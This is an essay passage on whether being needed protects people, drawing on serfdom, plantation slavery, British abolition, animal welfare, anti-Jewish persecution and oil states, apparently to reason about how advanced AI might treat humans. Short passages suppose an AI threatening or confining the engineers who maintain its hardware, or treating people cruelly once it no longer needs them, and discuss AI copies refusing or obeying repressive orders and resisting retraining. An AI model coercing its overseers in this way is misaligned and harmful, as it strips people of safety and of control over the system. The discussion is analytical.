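An army contains people with different consciences, so a ruler can't be sure how many will obey. Copies of one AI model will tend to make the same choice. They could all refuse an order if the training has worked, or all obey it if the training has failed or someone has secretly tampered with the model.

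Refusal also achieves little if the ruler can easily find a replacement, as happened when General Xu refused. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says it also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Other developers can train their models differently. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can try to train it not to refuse. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist such retraining, and not to lie or sabotage, even if someone has stolen its weights. Anthropic's reason is that an AI that fought its controllers whenever it thought them illegitimate would be dangerous if it was mistaken. As a result, however, a ruler who controlled the developer could respond to a refusal by retraining the model.

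The AI would also have to recognise what was happening. A soldier told to fire on a crowd can see what the order means. An AI asked to match names to addresses may not know that the names belong to protesters, especially if other copies are doing the rest of the work.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, machines that refused to take part in repression would raise χ, the chance that repression fails. In the example, if workers still earn 20% of output, the owners switch back to redistribution once χ reaches about 50%. If workers earn nothing, χ has to reach about 69%. The machines would therefore have to refuse more reliably as people's work lost value.

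## People who were needed and still oppressed

In the sixteenth century, Russian landowners were so short of workers that they competed for peasants, who could move to whichever estate offered the best terms. A hundred years later, most of those peasants' descendants were serfs, bound by law to a lord's estate. Their treatment did not improve as workers grew scarcer, which suggests that being needed is not enough to produce concern.

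### Free land and unfree workers

*The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) bases a general explanation of forced labour on the Russian case. Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own farm and needs 40 to survive. While good land is free for the taking, the family won't accept much less than 100 to work for a landowner, which leaves him almost nothing. If the law forbids the family to leave, he can take up to 60. Domar, an economist, concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, and most of its farms stayed small enough for a family to run.

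Forced workers usually produce less, but that may not persuade an owner to free them. Suppose the family would grow 80 sacks as serfs and 100 as free workers. As serfs, they need 40 sacks to survive, which leaves the landowner 40. If he frees them and hires them back, he keeps the 100 sacks minus their wage, so he comes out ahead only if the wage is below 60. Wages fall that low when the population has grown so much that people compete for land. Domar wrote that serfs then "become free provided they stay poor". In this account, workers gain their freedom when landowners have less need to compete for them.

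Moscow spent about half of the years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and Ivan the Terrible reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms. The state couldn't pay so many soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land and expected peasants to work it. But from 1552 Russia conquered the Volga region, and peasants left for its better soil. Great lords lured away many of those who stayed. The soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did. Mass armies later helped some soldiers win the vote, but in Russia the state's need for soldiers led it to take away peasants' freedom.

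Domar knew his explanation was incomplete, because free land leads to serfdom only if a government is willing and able to hold people in place. He left it to historians and political scientists to explain when governments do this.

### East and west after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in the late 1340s made workers scarce across much of the continent. Serfdom then disappeared in the west and grew harsher in the east. *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death* (Peters, 2023) attributes this difference to how rulers paid for their governments and wars.

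Landowners in both England and eastern Europe wanted to keep peasants from leaving. England's parliament passed a Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold down wages and restrict peasants' movement. But in 1427 England exempted employers from prosecution for breaking the statute, and serfdom there died out in practice during the fifteenth century. In Prussia, knights asked in 1444 for a law that no peasant could leave without a letter from his lord. Poland began tying its peasants to the land in 1496 and passed five more such laws by 1520.

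Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use for England, where land had become plentiful and serfdom failed to return. He suggested that the plague had divided the lords, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract new ones, while those who had lost few wanted to keep theirs from leaving. Peters describes the lords' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gained by offering another lord's peasants slightly better terms. Peasants benefited when lords failed to cooperate, and serfdom laws held the lords to their agreement not to compete for peasants.

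Several explanations of the divergence compete.

- *Towns.* Western Europe had more and larger towns, where a runaway serf could find work and freedom.
- *Peasant resistance.* The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on class struggle, and that peasants kept their freedom where they were well organised. But Russia and Bohemia also had well-organised villages, and lords often won over the village leaders with privileges.
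- *The grain trade.* Western demand for grain made forced labour on eastern estates more profitable. In many areas, however, the trade was older than serfdom, and in others lords sold most of their grain locally.
- *Royal finances.* Peters argues that rulers had good reasons to oppose serfdom, since it slowed growth and strengthened the nobles. They imposed it when they had nobody else to ask for money. In 1496 the Polish king needed at least 40,000 men to deter the Ottomans and could get them only from his nobles. English kings could tax wool exports and borrow from merchants.

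If Peters is right, dependence did win concessions, but the king depended on the nobles, who used their leverage against the peasants. Peasants in Aragon, in what is now Spain, had some leverage of their own. In the mid-fifteenth century, the nobles offered King Alfonso 30,000 florins for a military campaign, while associations of peasants who wanted their freedom offered 100,000. Alfonso took the peasants' side, then changed his policy more than once to get more money. The peasants won their freedom only after a civil war and a second revolt, and had to pay the crown a £50,000 fine.

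Historians also disagree about whether the two regions started from the same position. Bailey, in *Serfdom in medieval England*, argues that English serfdom was already weak when the plague arrived. Peters collects death rates of around 60% for England, France and Spain, but her table has no figures for Poland, Bohemia or Russia. *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)* describes the less urban east as comparatively less affected. The timing also complicates the comparison, since 84 of the 92 serfdom laws that Peters counted date from the sixteenth century or later, more than a century after the plague arrived. There are too few countries, and too many differences between them, for the comparison to show which explanation is right, but it does show that a shortage of workers is compatible with either outcome.

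### When scarcity frees workers and when it binds them

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer offers pay that depends on results and decides how much to spend on force, which includes guards, confiscated papers and courts that favor the employer. Force makes leaving worse for the worker, so the employer can pay her less and still keep her.

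Suppose guards let a lord pay a worker 20 less each time her harvest succeeds. If he asks for little effort and half the harvests succeed, the guards save him 10 a year on average. If he makes her work hard and four in five succeed, the guards save him 16. Guards who cost 12 a year are therefore worth hiring only if he wants hard work. In the model, anything that makes hard work more valuable to employers also makes them use more force.

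A shortage of workers reduces output and raises its price, so each successful harvest is worth more to the lord, which encourages him to use force. This is Domar's effect. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, so the lord has to pay them more for each successful harvest. He therefore asks for less effort and has less use for guards. Force increases if the value of the harvest rises by more than workers' potential earnings elsewhere.

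That outside option depends on more than what free employers pay, because a runaway may end up under another lord who uses force. Suppose free work pays 90 after a plague, and lords' force makes each escape worse by 20. The outside option is worth 90 if runaways always reach free work, but only 50 if two in three end up on another lord's estate each time and have to run again.

| | Value of a successful harvest | Worker's outside option | Difference | Force |
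|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 | |
| After it, where runaways reach free work | 130 | 90 | 40 | falls |
| After it, where two in three end up with another lord | 130 | 50 | 80 | rises |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the second row and eastern Europe the third. Grain prices fell after the Black Death, which is one difficulty for this view. In England, wheat cost about half as much in the later fifteenth century as before the plague, and the price of rye in Königsberg, on the Baltic, fell by 53% between 1399 and 1508. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to western demand for eastern grain, but that explanation may fit the later serfdom laws better than the early ones.

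Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems, because every estate is subject to the same laws. *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) studies labour contracts from Estonian manors around three plagues between 1601 and 1712. The last plague killed about 57% of the population, and death rates varied widely between neighbouring manors for no apparent reason. After each plague, the manors that had lost more people required more days of forced labour for the same amount of land. German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. Raster finds that the shortage of workers increased forced labour more where serfs had fewer alternatives. When the abolition of serfdom allowed people to move, they went on average to manors that required fewer days.

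In *Was Domar Right?* (2021), Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards found the same pattern in Bohemia in 1757. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour, although the effect was modest. Bohemian law made landlords return each other's runaways, and fewer than 1 in 200 rural people were free. So Domar's hypothesis holds up well where workers had almost no way to leave.

### Plantation slavery

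Planters in the Americas depended on their workers at least as much as Russian landowners did. They had fertile land and crops that Europe wanted, but could not have grown nearly as much without enslaved people. By 1860 there were almost four million enslaved people in the American South, and cotton made up more than half of all US exports. Senator James Hammond of South Carolina boasted in 1858 that no power on earth would dare make war on cotton. The leverage he described belonged to the planters, because they could withhold the cotton and the enslaved people who picked it could not.

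Slave owners blocked nearly every alternative to working for them. The law treated enslaved people as property, patrols caught runaways, and from 1850 a federal law required officials in free states to help return them. Enslaved people could still work slowly, break tools or hide for a while, which sometimes won them small concessions.

Owners' need for labor did get enslaved people food, at least when they were old enough to be useful. The economic historian Richard Steckel studied heights recorded on the manifests of ships that carried enslaved people along the American coast. The children were extremely short, even compared with those in other poor populations, but they caught up considerably in their teens, which Steckel attributed to a better diet once they started work. Need also made owners pay for results. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research finding that forced workers often received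 an income close to that of similar free workers. In their model, such workers can be reasonably well paid and still very badly off, because employers who want more effort use both rewards and force.

The model also implies that a forced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because an hour of her effort is worth more to him. A free worker would normally benefit from being more valuable. Events in the South fit this prediction. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated the fibre from the seeds, made slavery much more profitable. Between 1790 and 1860, owners, many of whom described themselves as fatherly, and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older slave states to the new cotton lands, splitting up many families.

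Owners also did more to keep enslaved people alive when replacing them cost more. Jamaica received about a million captives from Africa, some of whom traders shipped on to other colonies, yet only about 311,000 people were enslaved there when Britain ended slavery in 1834. Sugar work and tropical disease killed many, and planters had little reason to help mothers raise children while they could buy new captives. When campaigners in Britain threatened the supply, Jamaica's planters became more interested in births, and a law of 1792 exempted mothers of six living children from hard labour. Barclay's model predicts this change in treatment when a useful partner becomes harder to replace, but planters still had no reason to offer freedom.

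During the American Civil War, enslaved people could flee to the Union army. Perhaps half a million reached its lines, and many worked or fought for the Union. W. E. B. Du Bois later called this a general strike. The South needed their labour as much as ever, but many of them could now withhold it.

### When need protects people

These cases show that being needed does not guarantee people concern, or even decent treatment. It protects them only if they can withhold what others need, nobody can easily force them to provide it, and they are hard to replace.

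How easily people can be forced to work depends partly on the task. It is easier for a lord to check that someone has ploughed a field than that they have looked after a sick horse properly. Klein and colleagues describe how landlords in Bohemia used forced labour for simple tasks that were easy to supervise, and paid servants and labourers for work that needed care or skill. Often the same local serfs did both kinds of work, forced on some days and paid on others. The trading networks of Muslim merchants in India's medieval ports were harder still to take by force, and those merchants could also sail away.

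People can also keep the right to leave but lose most of the bargaining power it gives them. English peasants were free by the sixteenth century, when landowners turned much of their cropland into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer workers. Tenants displaced by sheep could go where they liked, but their landlords no longer needed them to stay.

An AI could therefore treat people badly long before it stopped needing them. If it could threaten the engineers who maintained its hardware, or keep them from working elsewhere, its dependence on them would give it a reason to control them.

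## Concern for those who could offer or threaten nothing

In 1845 the British parliament authorised the Royal Navy to search Brazilian ships for captives from Africa. The captives could neither help nor harm Britain, and Britain had commercial reasons to leave the ships alone. If people cared only about those they need or fear, Britain would have had no reason to look for them.

### What abolition cost Britain

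Few countries had more to lose than Britain from ending the slave trade. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic, and by 1805 British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to free more than 800,000 people in the colonies. Britain then pressed other countries until Cuba, the last large importer, stopped in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease.

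The government's own costs were a small part of this, at 0.22% of national income a year: 0.05% for patrols, diplomacy and courts, 0.09% for compensation to slave owners, and 0.08% in lost customs revenue. That is about what rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. The rest came from higher sugar prices and lost business, much of which was the slave trade itself. Estimates of these losses depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but the losses were real. Competitors kept buying captives, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15% by 1850.

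The £20 million in compensation was about 5% of a year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). All of it went to the owners, and most of the people they had enslaved had to keep working for them as "apprentices" until 1838. Taxpayers paid the compensation, and from 1835 to 1846 consumers paid more than £5 million a year extra for sugar because import duties kept out cheaper slave-grown sugar. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers had petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, even though they expected its abolition to reduce their exports to Africa.

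### Interest, revolt, religion and votes

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape say historians now consider this account discredited, because the trade and the colonies were both flourishing when Parliament acted. Another possible motive is that Britain, having given up slaves itself, wanted to deny them to its competitors, but by the late 1830s this mainly made sugar more expensive for British consumers. Almost the only people who stood to gain were the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence.

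Slave revolts explain more, but mostly outside Britain. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up and gained the leverage to win their freedom. A French commissioner who needed soldiers declared them free in 1793, and France extended emancipation to all its colonies the next year. When Napoleon tried to restore slavery, the formerly enslaved people defeated his army and founded their own state in 1804. In Britain, fear of revolution in France and its colonies stalled abolition for more than a decade.

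A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 did more to help abolition. Planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. The abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons in 1832 that there would be civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. The revolt probably hastened the abolition act of 1833, but it can't explain why Britain spent another three decades pursuing other countries' slave ships.

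Most of the movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They believed that Africans were God's children, able to reason and to be saved, and that slavery hindered both. They also feared that God would punish them. Quakers asked in a 1783 pamphlet, "can it be expected that this great iniquity will go unpunished?" Kaufmann and Pape think this fear was the abolitionists' strongest motive, and that they cared more about reforming England than about foreigners.

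If so, the abolitionists did believe that someone with power over them cared how they treated Africans. This looks like the case in which Ruth treats Adam well to please a third party. But fear of God gave people a reason to oppose slavery only if they already thought it a sin, and for centuries most Christians had not thought so.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be ahistorical to deny the role of Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing. They would like to think that people could have turned against slavery without it, but conclude that humanity's moral development was "more fragile than that". In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell point out that religion has also served to justify slavery, so something else must have decided whether it supported or opposed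 the practice. This makes Christianity look less decisive without making the outcome look any less accidental. Revolutionary France abolished slavery while hostile to the Church, but it was a historically Christian country facing a slave revolt, so it is a poor test of whether secular argument would have been enough.

Leverage over Parliament came from people who cared about captives at sea, not from the captives themselves. Before 1807, only about 30 members of the Commons were firmly committed to abolition on religious grounds, too few to pass laws by conviction alone. Kaufmann and Pape argue that these members succeeded when larger parties needed the credit or the votes that came with their cause, an arrangement they call a "saintly logroll". After the Reform Act of 1832 gave many Dissenters the vote, they made up about 21% of the electorate. From 1835 to 1857, the two main parties' shares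 of the vote were between 4 and 16 points apart. A party that relied on Dissenters and led by 52% to 48% would have fallen behind if a tenth of them had changed sides.

Marginal Revolution reports research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on the naval patrols, which used more than 14% of the fleet at their peak and freed about 150,000 people. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main influence on how members of Parliament voted on attempts to end the patrols. The blogger, who usually looks for self-interest behind political decisions, accepts their conclusion. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on the Dissenters' votes. Both explanations depend on some people already caring about the slave trade's victims, because the patrols brought Britain no obvious material benefit.

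The concern had limits. Britain was willing to pay for a navy to chase slave ships, but not to keep paying more for sugar grown without slaves. In 1841 abolitionists helped bring down a government that proposed to let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms. Five years later Parliament let it in anyway, because cheap sugar was popular. Brazil and Cuba then grew more, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year.

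### Safety and surplus

Buchanan and Powell argue that much of modern morality no longer depends on strategic capacities, their term for the power to contribute to cooperation or disrupt it. Many countries pay for the care of severely disabled people, restrict experiments on animals, and recognise rights that don't depend on a person's usefulness. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives an account closer to the dependence thesis. As Buchanan and Powell read him, morality progresses by bringing more partners into cooperation, and excluding the world's poor is becoming imprudent because technology makes it easier for them to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that global inequality mainly harms the poor themselves, and that rich countries lose little by it.

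Buchanan and Powell reserve the term "moral progress in the robust sense" for improvements that people make partly for moral reasons. In AD 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire. If he did this to raise taxes and recruit soldiers, as some historians suspect, many people became better off without anyone becoming more moral. The schools that British factory owners supported would not qualify either if the owners only wanted skilled workers.

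Buchanan and Powell explain when moral concern widens by analogy with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. The armour slows the flea down, so it is worth growing only where there is danger. Buchanan and Powell think people likewise develop a narrow, hostile morality when they see signs of threat from outsiders, such as infection, raids or competition for scarce food, and that a more inclusive morality can develop where those signs are absent. They therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, which societies can sustain once they have physical safety and more than they need to survive.

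As evidence, Buchanan and Powell note that opposition to slavery and concern for animals spread around the time productivity began to grow rapidly in Britain and western Europe. Racist behaviour also tends to increase in severe economic downturns, and epidemics can lead to harsher treatment of immigrants. They warn that inclusive attitudes can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have.

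The match in timing is loose, because growing wealth also increased the demand for sugar, and the slave trade peaked in the 1780s. Comfortable people can also be cruel. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an affectionate grandmother in pre-revolutionary France. She approved of the hanging of thirteen local people who had protested against taxes, and of the death of their leader by torture. They blame extreme inequality, which kept her from recognising her neighbours as people who could suffer. In their account, safety and surplus allow concern for others but do not guarantee it. An AI that had both might still treat people as she did.

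### Animals

In about 243 BC the Indian emperor Ashoka published a list of animals under his protection. It included parrots, bats, tortoises and squirrels, and ended with all four-footed creatures that were "neither useful nor edible". Modern laws have gone further, but they too have usually protected animals less where people had more to lose from protecting them.

- *1822.* Britain made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep cruelly.
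- *1835.* Britain banned bull-baiting and cockfighting. Fox hunting with hounds, a sport of the landed classes, remained legal in England until 2005.
- *1958.* The United States required meat companies that supplied the federal government to stun livestock before killing them, and later extended the rule to others. It does not cover chickens.
- *1999.* The European Union decided to ban bare battery cages for hens from 2012. Farmers can still use cages with a nest and a perch that allow each hen 750 square centimetres, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper.
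- *2022.* Britain recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, after a review of about 300 scientific studies. The law set up a committee to advise on policy but did not ban any method of catching or cooking them.

Figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization show that people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, or about ten for every person alive. Roughly nine in ten are chickens, and most live on industrial farms.

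Buchanan and Powell regard animal protection laws as strong evidence of concern, because enforcing them costs money and the animals can give nothing in return. Some of the laws also had other motives. Nineteenth-century reformers often argued that cruelty to animals made people violent towards one another, and the act of 1835 was partly an attempt to control the amusements of the poor. Protecting octopuses is harder to explain by self-interest. People therefore seem to have some concern for creatures that can offer or threaten nothing, but that concern has rarely prevailed when it would have made meat much more expensive.

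Kitcher suggests that domestication brought animals into an expanded cooperative society, and that people have come to care about their interests as a result. But chickens contribute far more to human life than squirrels do, and people treat chickens far worse. Like enslaved people on plantations, chickens are valuable to their owners and cannot refuse to work. People treat dogs better, partly because dogs' owners can complain on their behalf.

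Some animals have also lost their usefulness. Whale oil once lit lamps and went into margarine, but by 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, most countries had substitutes. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and cars replaced them. Owners bred fewer and sent many to slaughter. Unlike whales, which benefited when people left them alone, working horses had depended on people for food and shelter.

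### Gods, ancestors and traitors

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern objects that accounts of a steadily expanding moral circle omit those who have dropped out of it. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state, worshippers filled temples with food and treasure for the gods, and families tended their ancestors' graves. Many societies also held certain animals sacred, including snakes, which have since lost that status.

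One reply is that people changed their factual beliefs, not their values. *The Moral Circle Is Not a Circle* argues that people stopped counting gods and ancestors among the things that exist, and that most people were already unconcerned about farmed animals before factory farming began. Gwern quotes a similar point from C. S. Lewis, who said a man is not humane for giving up mousetraps if he thinks there are no mice. The reply works well for gods but less well for ancestors, since nobody doubts that ancestors existed.

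Gods and ancestors also fit the dependence thesis better than Gwern's essay suggests. People who made offerings to them commonly believed these beings could send rain, victory or disease, so part of what looked like concern may have been an attempt to stay on good terms with beings they thought dangerous. Respect for gods and ancestors declined as fewer people believed in that power.

The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and Gwern asks whether Americans have become more merciful or only safer. No modern traitor could open the way to an invasion, as Benedict Arnold tried to do during the American Revolution. The government did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for passing on nuclear secrets, at a time when it felt threatened. Gwern suspects that Americans would stop being merciful if they were in real danger, as Buchanan and Powell's theory also predicts.

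### Infants and disabled people

Infants and severely disabled people can seldom help or threaten anyone, but their relatives can vote, protest and go to court. The Nazi government gassed about 70,000 disabled patients before Hitler halted that programme in August 1941, partly because of protests by relatives and clergy. Medical staff then killed many more by starvation and drugs, which outsiders were less likely to notice.

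Pressure from relatives explains the protection of infants less well. A Roman father could legally decide to abandon a newborn, and a law of AD 374 that made killing an infant a capital crime restricted fathers themselves. The emperors were Christian by then, so religious belief is the likelier cause. But such protection has not grown steadily. Gwern notes that different societies have required, banned and permitted infanticide and abortion at different times.

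### Did the habit of fairness spread beyond need?

Someone who believes that need made people kinder can accept most of these examples. On this view, people first learned to treat strangers fairly because they needed them, and the habit then spread to beings they did not need. A shopkeeper who learns to deal honestly with foreigners may grow uneasy about slavery, and later about bull-baiting. British abolitionists fit this explanation well. About 75% of Dissenters were middle class or artisans, compared with 34% of the population, so they probably dealt with strangers more than most people did.

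Buchanan and Powell criticise a biological version of this idea, a form of the Big Mistake Hypothesis. It holds that images of distant suffering set off empathy that evolved for small groups. People had empathy for many thousands of years before they showed much concern for outsiders, so wider concern can't be an automatic result of empathy. Closeness doesn't reliably produce empathy either. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many killers attacked their own neighbours with machetes.

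Buchanan and Powell think any good explanation must include people's ability to examine their moral rules and change them, even to their own disadvantage. They find a hint of this in Charles Darwin, who wrote that as tribes united into nations, each person would see by simple reason that they should extend sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" would keep that sympathy from reaching people of all nations and races.

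The long delay is easier to explain if the habit came from culture, because large markets are recent too. Darwin's account allows for both causes, with life in larger communities widening people's sympathy and reasoning extending it further. Moral argument may even depend on an earlier habit of concern, because being told that a slave suffers as you would is unlikely to move you if you have never cared about anyone's suffering but your own.

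Looking at who gains protection can help separate habit from moral reasoning. A habit learned from dealing with people should spread most easily to beings that resemble or live alongside them, while moral reasoning should extend concern to any being that the evidence suggests can suffer, however strange it looks. People's preference for dogs over pigs looks like habit. Britain's recognition of octopuses and crabs as sentient looks more like reasoning, although it required very little sacrifice.

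Another way to test for this concern is to give people an argument and see what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity, and compared campus restaurant receipts from before and after the classes. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% in the other group. An argument therefore changed how these students acted towards animals that could do nothing for them, at least when the change required little sacrifice.

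But the students had grown up in a market society, so the argument may have worked because they already had a habit of fairness. Running the same experiment in communities that trade little with strangers would help show whether reasoning needs that habit. Another test is whether people stay concerned for a group after it stops being useful to them. They should if they still find the moral argument convincing, but if their concern was only a habit created by need, it may fade once the need is gone.

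## What happened to groups that stopped being needed

### England's Jews and the Crown

In March 1190 a mob massacred the Jews of York and burned the records of debts owed to them. Richard I was furious, partly because he had lost revenue. A century later his great-nephew Edward I expelled every Jew in England. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) attributes the change mainly to where the Crown got its money.

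The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, and by 1200 Jews did most of England's moneylending. There were perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in a population of about 4 million. After the York massacre, royal officials recorded every loan a Jew made and kept the records in locked chests. The records protected lenders, because the king's officers enforced the debts, but the king could also see from them exactly how much he could take. He could tax Jews whenever he liked without asking parliament. Henry III demanded about £13,000 in the early 1240s and another £40,000 in 1244, which ruined some of the richest lenders. He also forbade Jews to leave the country.

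To pay these taxes, lenders sold their loans cheaply to courtiers, who seized land from knights who couldn't repay. The knights' representatives in parliament wanted Jewish lending stopped. In 1275 Edward banned it and got a tax on wool exports in return, which soon became one of the Crown's main sources of income. In 1290, deep in debt, he asked for another tax. Parliament granted one that raised about £116,000, the largest single tax any medieval English king received. Koyama argues that members did not trust Edward to keep his ban on lending, and that only expelling the Jews could convince them he would.

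Edward gained little directly from the expulsion. He seized debts worth £20,000 and never collected most of them, and Koyama thinks the Jews were still worth more to him than that. But by 1290 he needed parliament far more than he needed them. So a group can lose its protection while it is still useful if its protector comes to depend on people who want the group gone.

The University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* gives more weight to religious hatred, including the hatred expressed in invented stories that Jews murdered Christian children. Koyama notes that such hatred was much older than 1290, so it can't explain the timing. Hatred may explain why the knights insisted on expulsion, and the king's finances explain why he agreed when he did.

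### Moneylenders in the German Reformation

Germany is a better test, because the need for Jewish lenders fell in some cities and not in others. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestants increasingly lent money themselves, while the Catholic Church tightened its ban on lending at interest. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) uses this difference to study whether losing their special role as lenders put Jews in danger.

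They recorded whether people in each of 1,298 cities had killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700. They then compared the change in cities that became Protestant with the change in cities that stayed Catholic. Persecution became rarer overall, but after the Reformation the chance that a city persecuted Jews in a given century fell by 5.2 percentage points less in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones. The average chance over the whole period was 13%.

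This shift happened almost entirely in cities where Jews had been moneylenders. Among such cities that also relied mainly on trade, the chance of persecution in a given century rose from about 30% to 40% in Protestant cities and fell from about 40% to 10% in Catholic ones. Where Jews had not lent money, Protestant and Catholic cities changed in much the same way.

The obvious alternative explanation, Martin Luther's preaching, doesn't easily explain why moneylending cities changed most. Luther urged his followers to burn synagogues and drive the Jews out, but he attacked all Jews, whatever their work. Becker and Pascali also compared areas under Lutheran and Calvinist rulers. John Calvin was less openly hostile to Jews than Luther and more willing to accept lending at interest, yet the shift towards persecution was generally larger in the Calvinist areas, although the difference was rarely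 statistically significant.

Evidence of moneylending may also have survived best in cities that had pogroms, since chroniclers wrote more about Jews when someone attacked them. Becker and Pascali therefore used each city's specialisation in trade to predict whether Jews had lent money there. This produced a larger estimated effect, but the method works only if trade did not influence how Protestant and Catholic cities diverged in any other way.

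Jews in Protestant cities had become competitors as well as being less needed, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes. The difference matters because people may ignore a neighbour they don't need, but they have a reason to get rid of a rival. In the Indian ports that Jha studied, tolerance survived the end of the old trade, but the two communities there had found new ways to be useful to each other.

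### Pogroms in the Russian Empire

In the nineteenth century most of the Russian Empire's Jews had to live in a western region called the Pale of Settlement, and the law kept most of them out of farming. Jews made up about 11% of the population there, but 92% of grain traders and 37% of moneylenders. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) found that in certain years this specialisation put them in greater danger, although by the reasoning that explains the German results it should have protected them.

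Researchers divided the Pale of Settlement into 576 areas and recorded pogroms in each from 1800 to 1927. In an average year, the chance of a pogrom in an area was 0.5%. A bad harvest made no difference in politically calm times, and even the great famine of 1891 did not set off a wave of pogroms. But when the country was in turmoil because of a lost war, a revolution or the murder of the tsar, a local crop failure raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8.

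The risk of a pogrom depended on how many of an area's lenders and grain traders were Jewish. When turmoil, crop failure and high prices came together, the chance of a pogrom was about zero in areas where no lenders and the smallest share of grain traders were Jewish, and 12.5% where all of the lenders and grain traders were. Areas where Jews dominated other kinds of trade were not at greater risk, which is hard to explain if people were simply blaming Jews for their misfortunes.

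Grosfeld and colleagues explain this in terms of repeated dealings. Suppose a peasant whose crop has failed owes a lender 10 roubles, and his future business will bring the lender 2 roubles a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future business is worth 18 roubles today, so the lender does better to forgive the debt and keep the customer. If a revolution lowers the discount factor to 0.5, because neither man knows whether he will still be in business next year, it is worth only 2 roubles. The lender then demands his money, the peasant can't pay, and some debtors turn to violence.

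This explanation is an inference from when and where the pogroms happened. Jews might also have gone into lending and grain trading where their neighbours already hated them most. Grosfeld and colleagues' results held when they accounted for older hatred, which they measured using earlier violence and the places where printers had published antisemitic books. If they are right, the peasants needed loans as much as ever, and the relationship failed because neither side could count on its future. People who expect to stop needing each other may therefore fall out well before the need ends.

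### Governments that live on oil

A government funded by taxes needs people to work and pay them, while one funded by oil needs only a few thousand engineers and some guards for the wells. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross argued that oil hinders democracy in three ways. Governments can keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say. They can also afford more police and soldiers. The economy can grow without the education and skilled work that help people to organise.

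A ruler with oil can still gain something by investing in his people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler collects 20 a year in taxes. Spending 5 on schools would raise this to 28, but it would also give him a 5% chance of losing power and all his income, because educated people organise more easily.

| | Ruler's expected income without schools | With schools |
|---|---|---|
| No oil | 20 | 21.9 |
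| Oil income of 200 | 220 | 211.9 |

The schools bring in as much extra tax with oil as without it, but he refuses to build them because he now has much more to lose.

Researchers dispute whether real governments behave like this. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that earlier studies mostly compared one country with another over short periods. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, and a badly governed country may rely on oil because it has developed little else. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over much longer periods, and found no sign that growing more dependent on natural resources weakened a country's democracy or made a move towards democracy less complete.

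In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyze Haber and Menaldo's data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments in developing countries later took control of that money, and Andersen and Ross find that oil wealth became a clear obstacle to democracy from about 1980. This fits the theory, since a ruler can only become independent of taxpayers if the oil money reaches him. But many countries without oil became democratic after 1980 for other reasons, including the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the comparison could overstate oil's effect.

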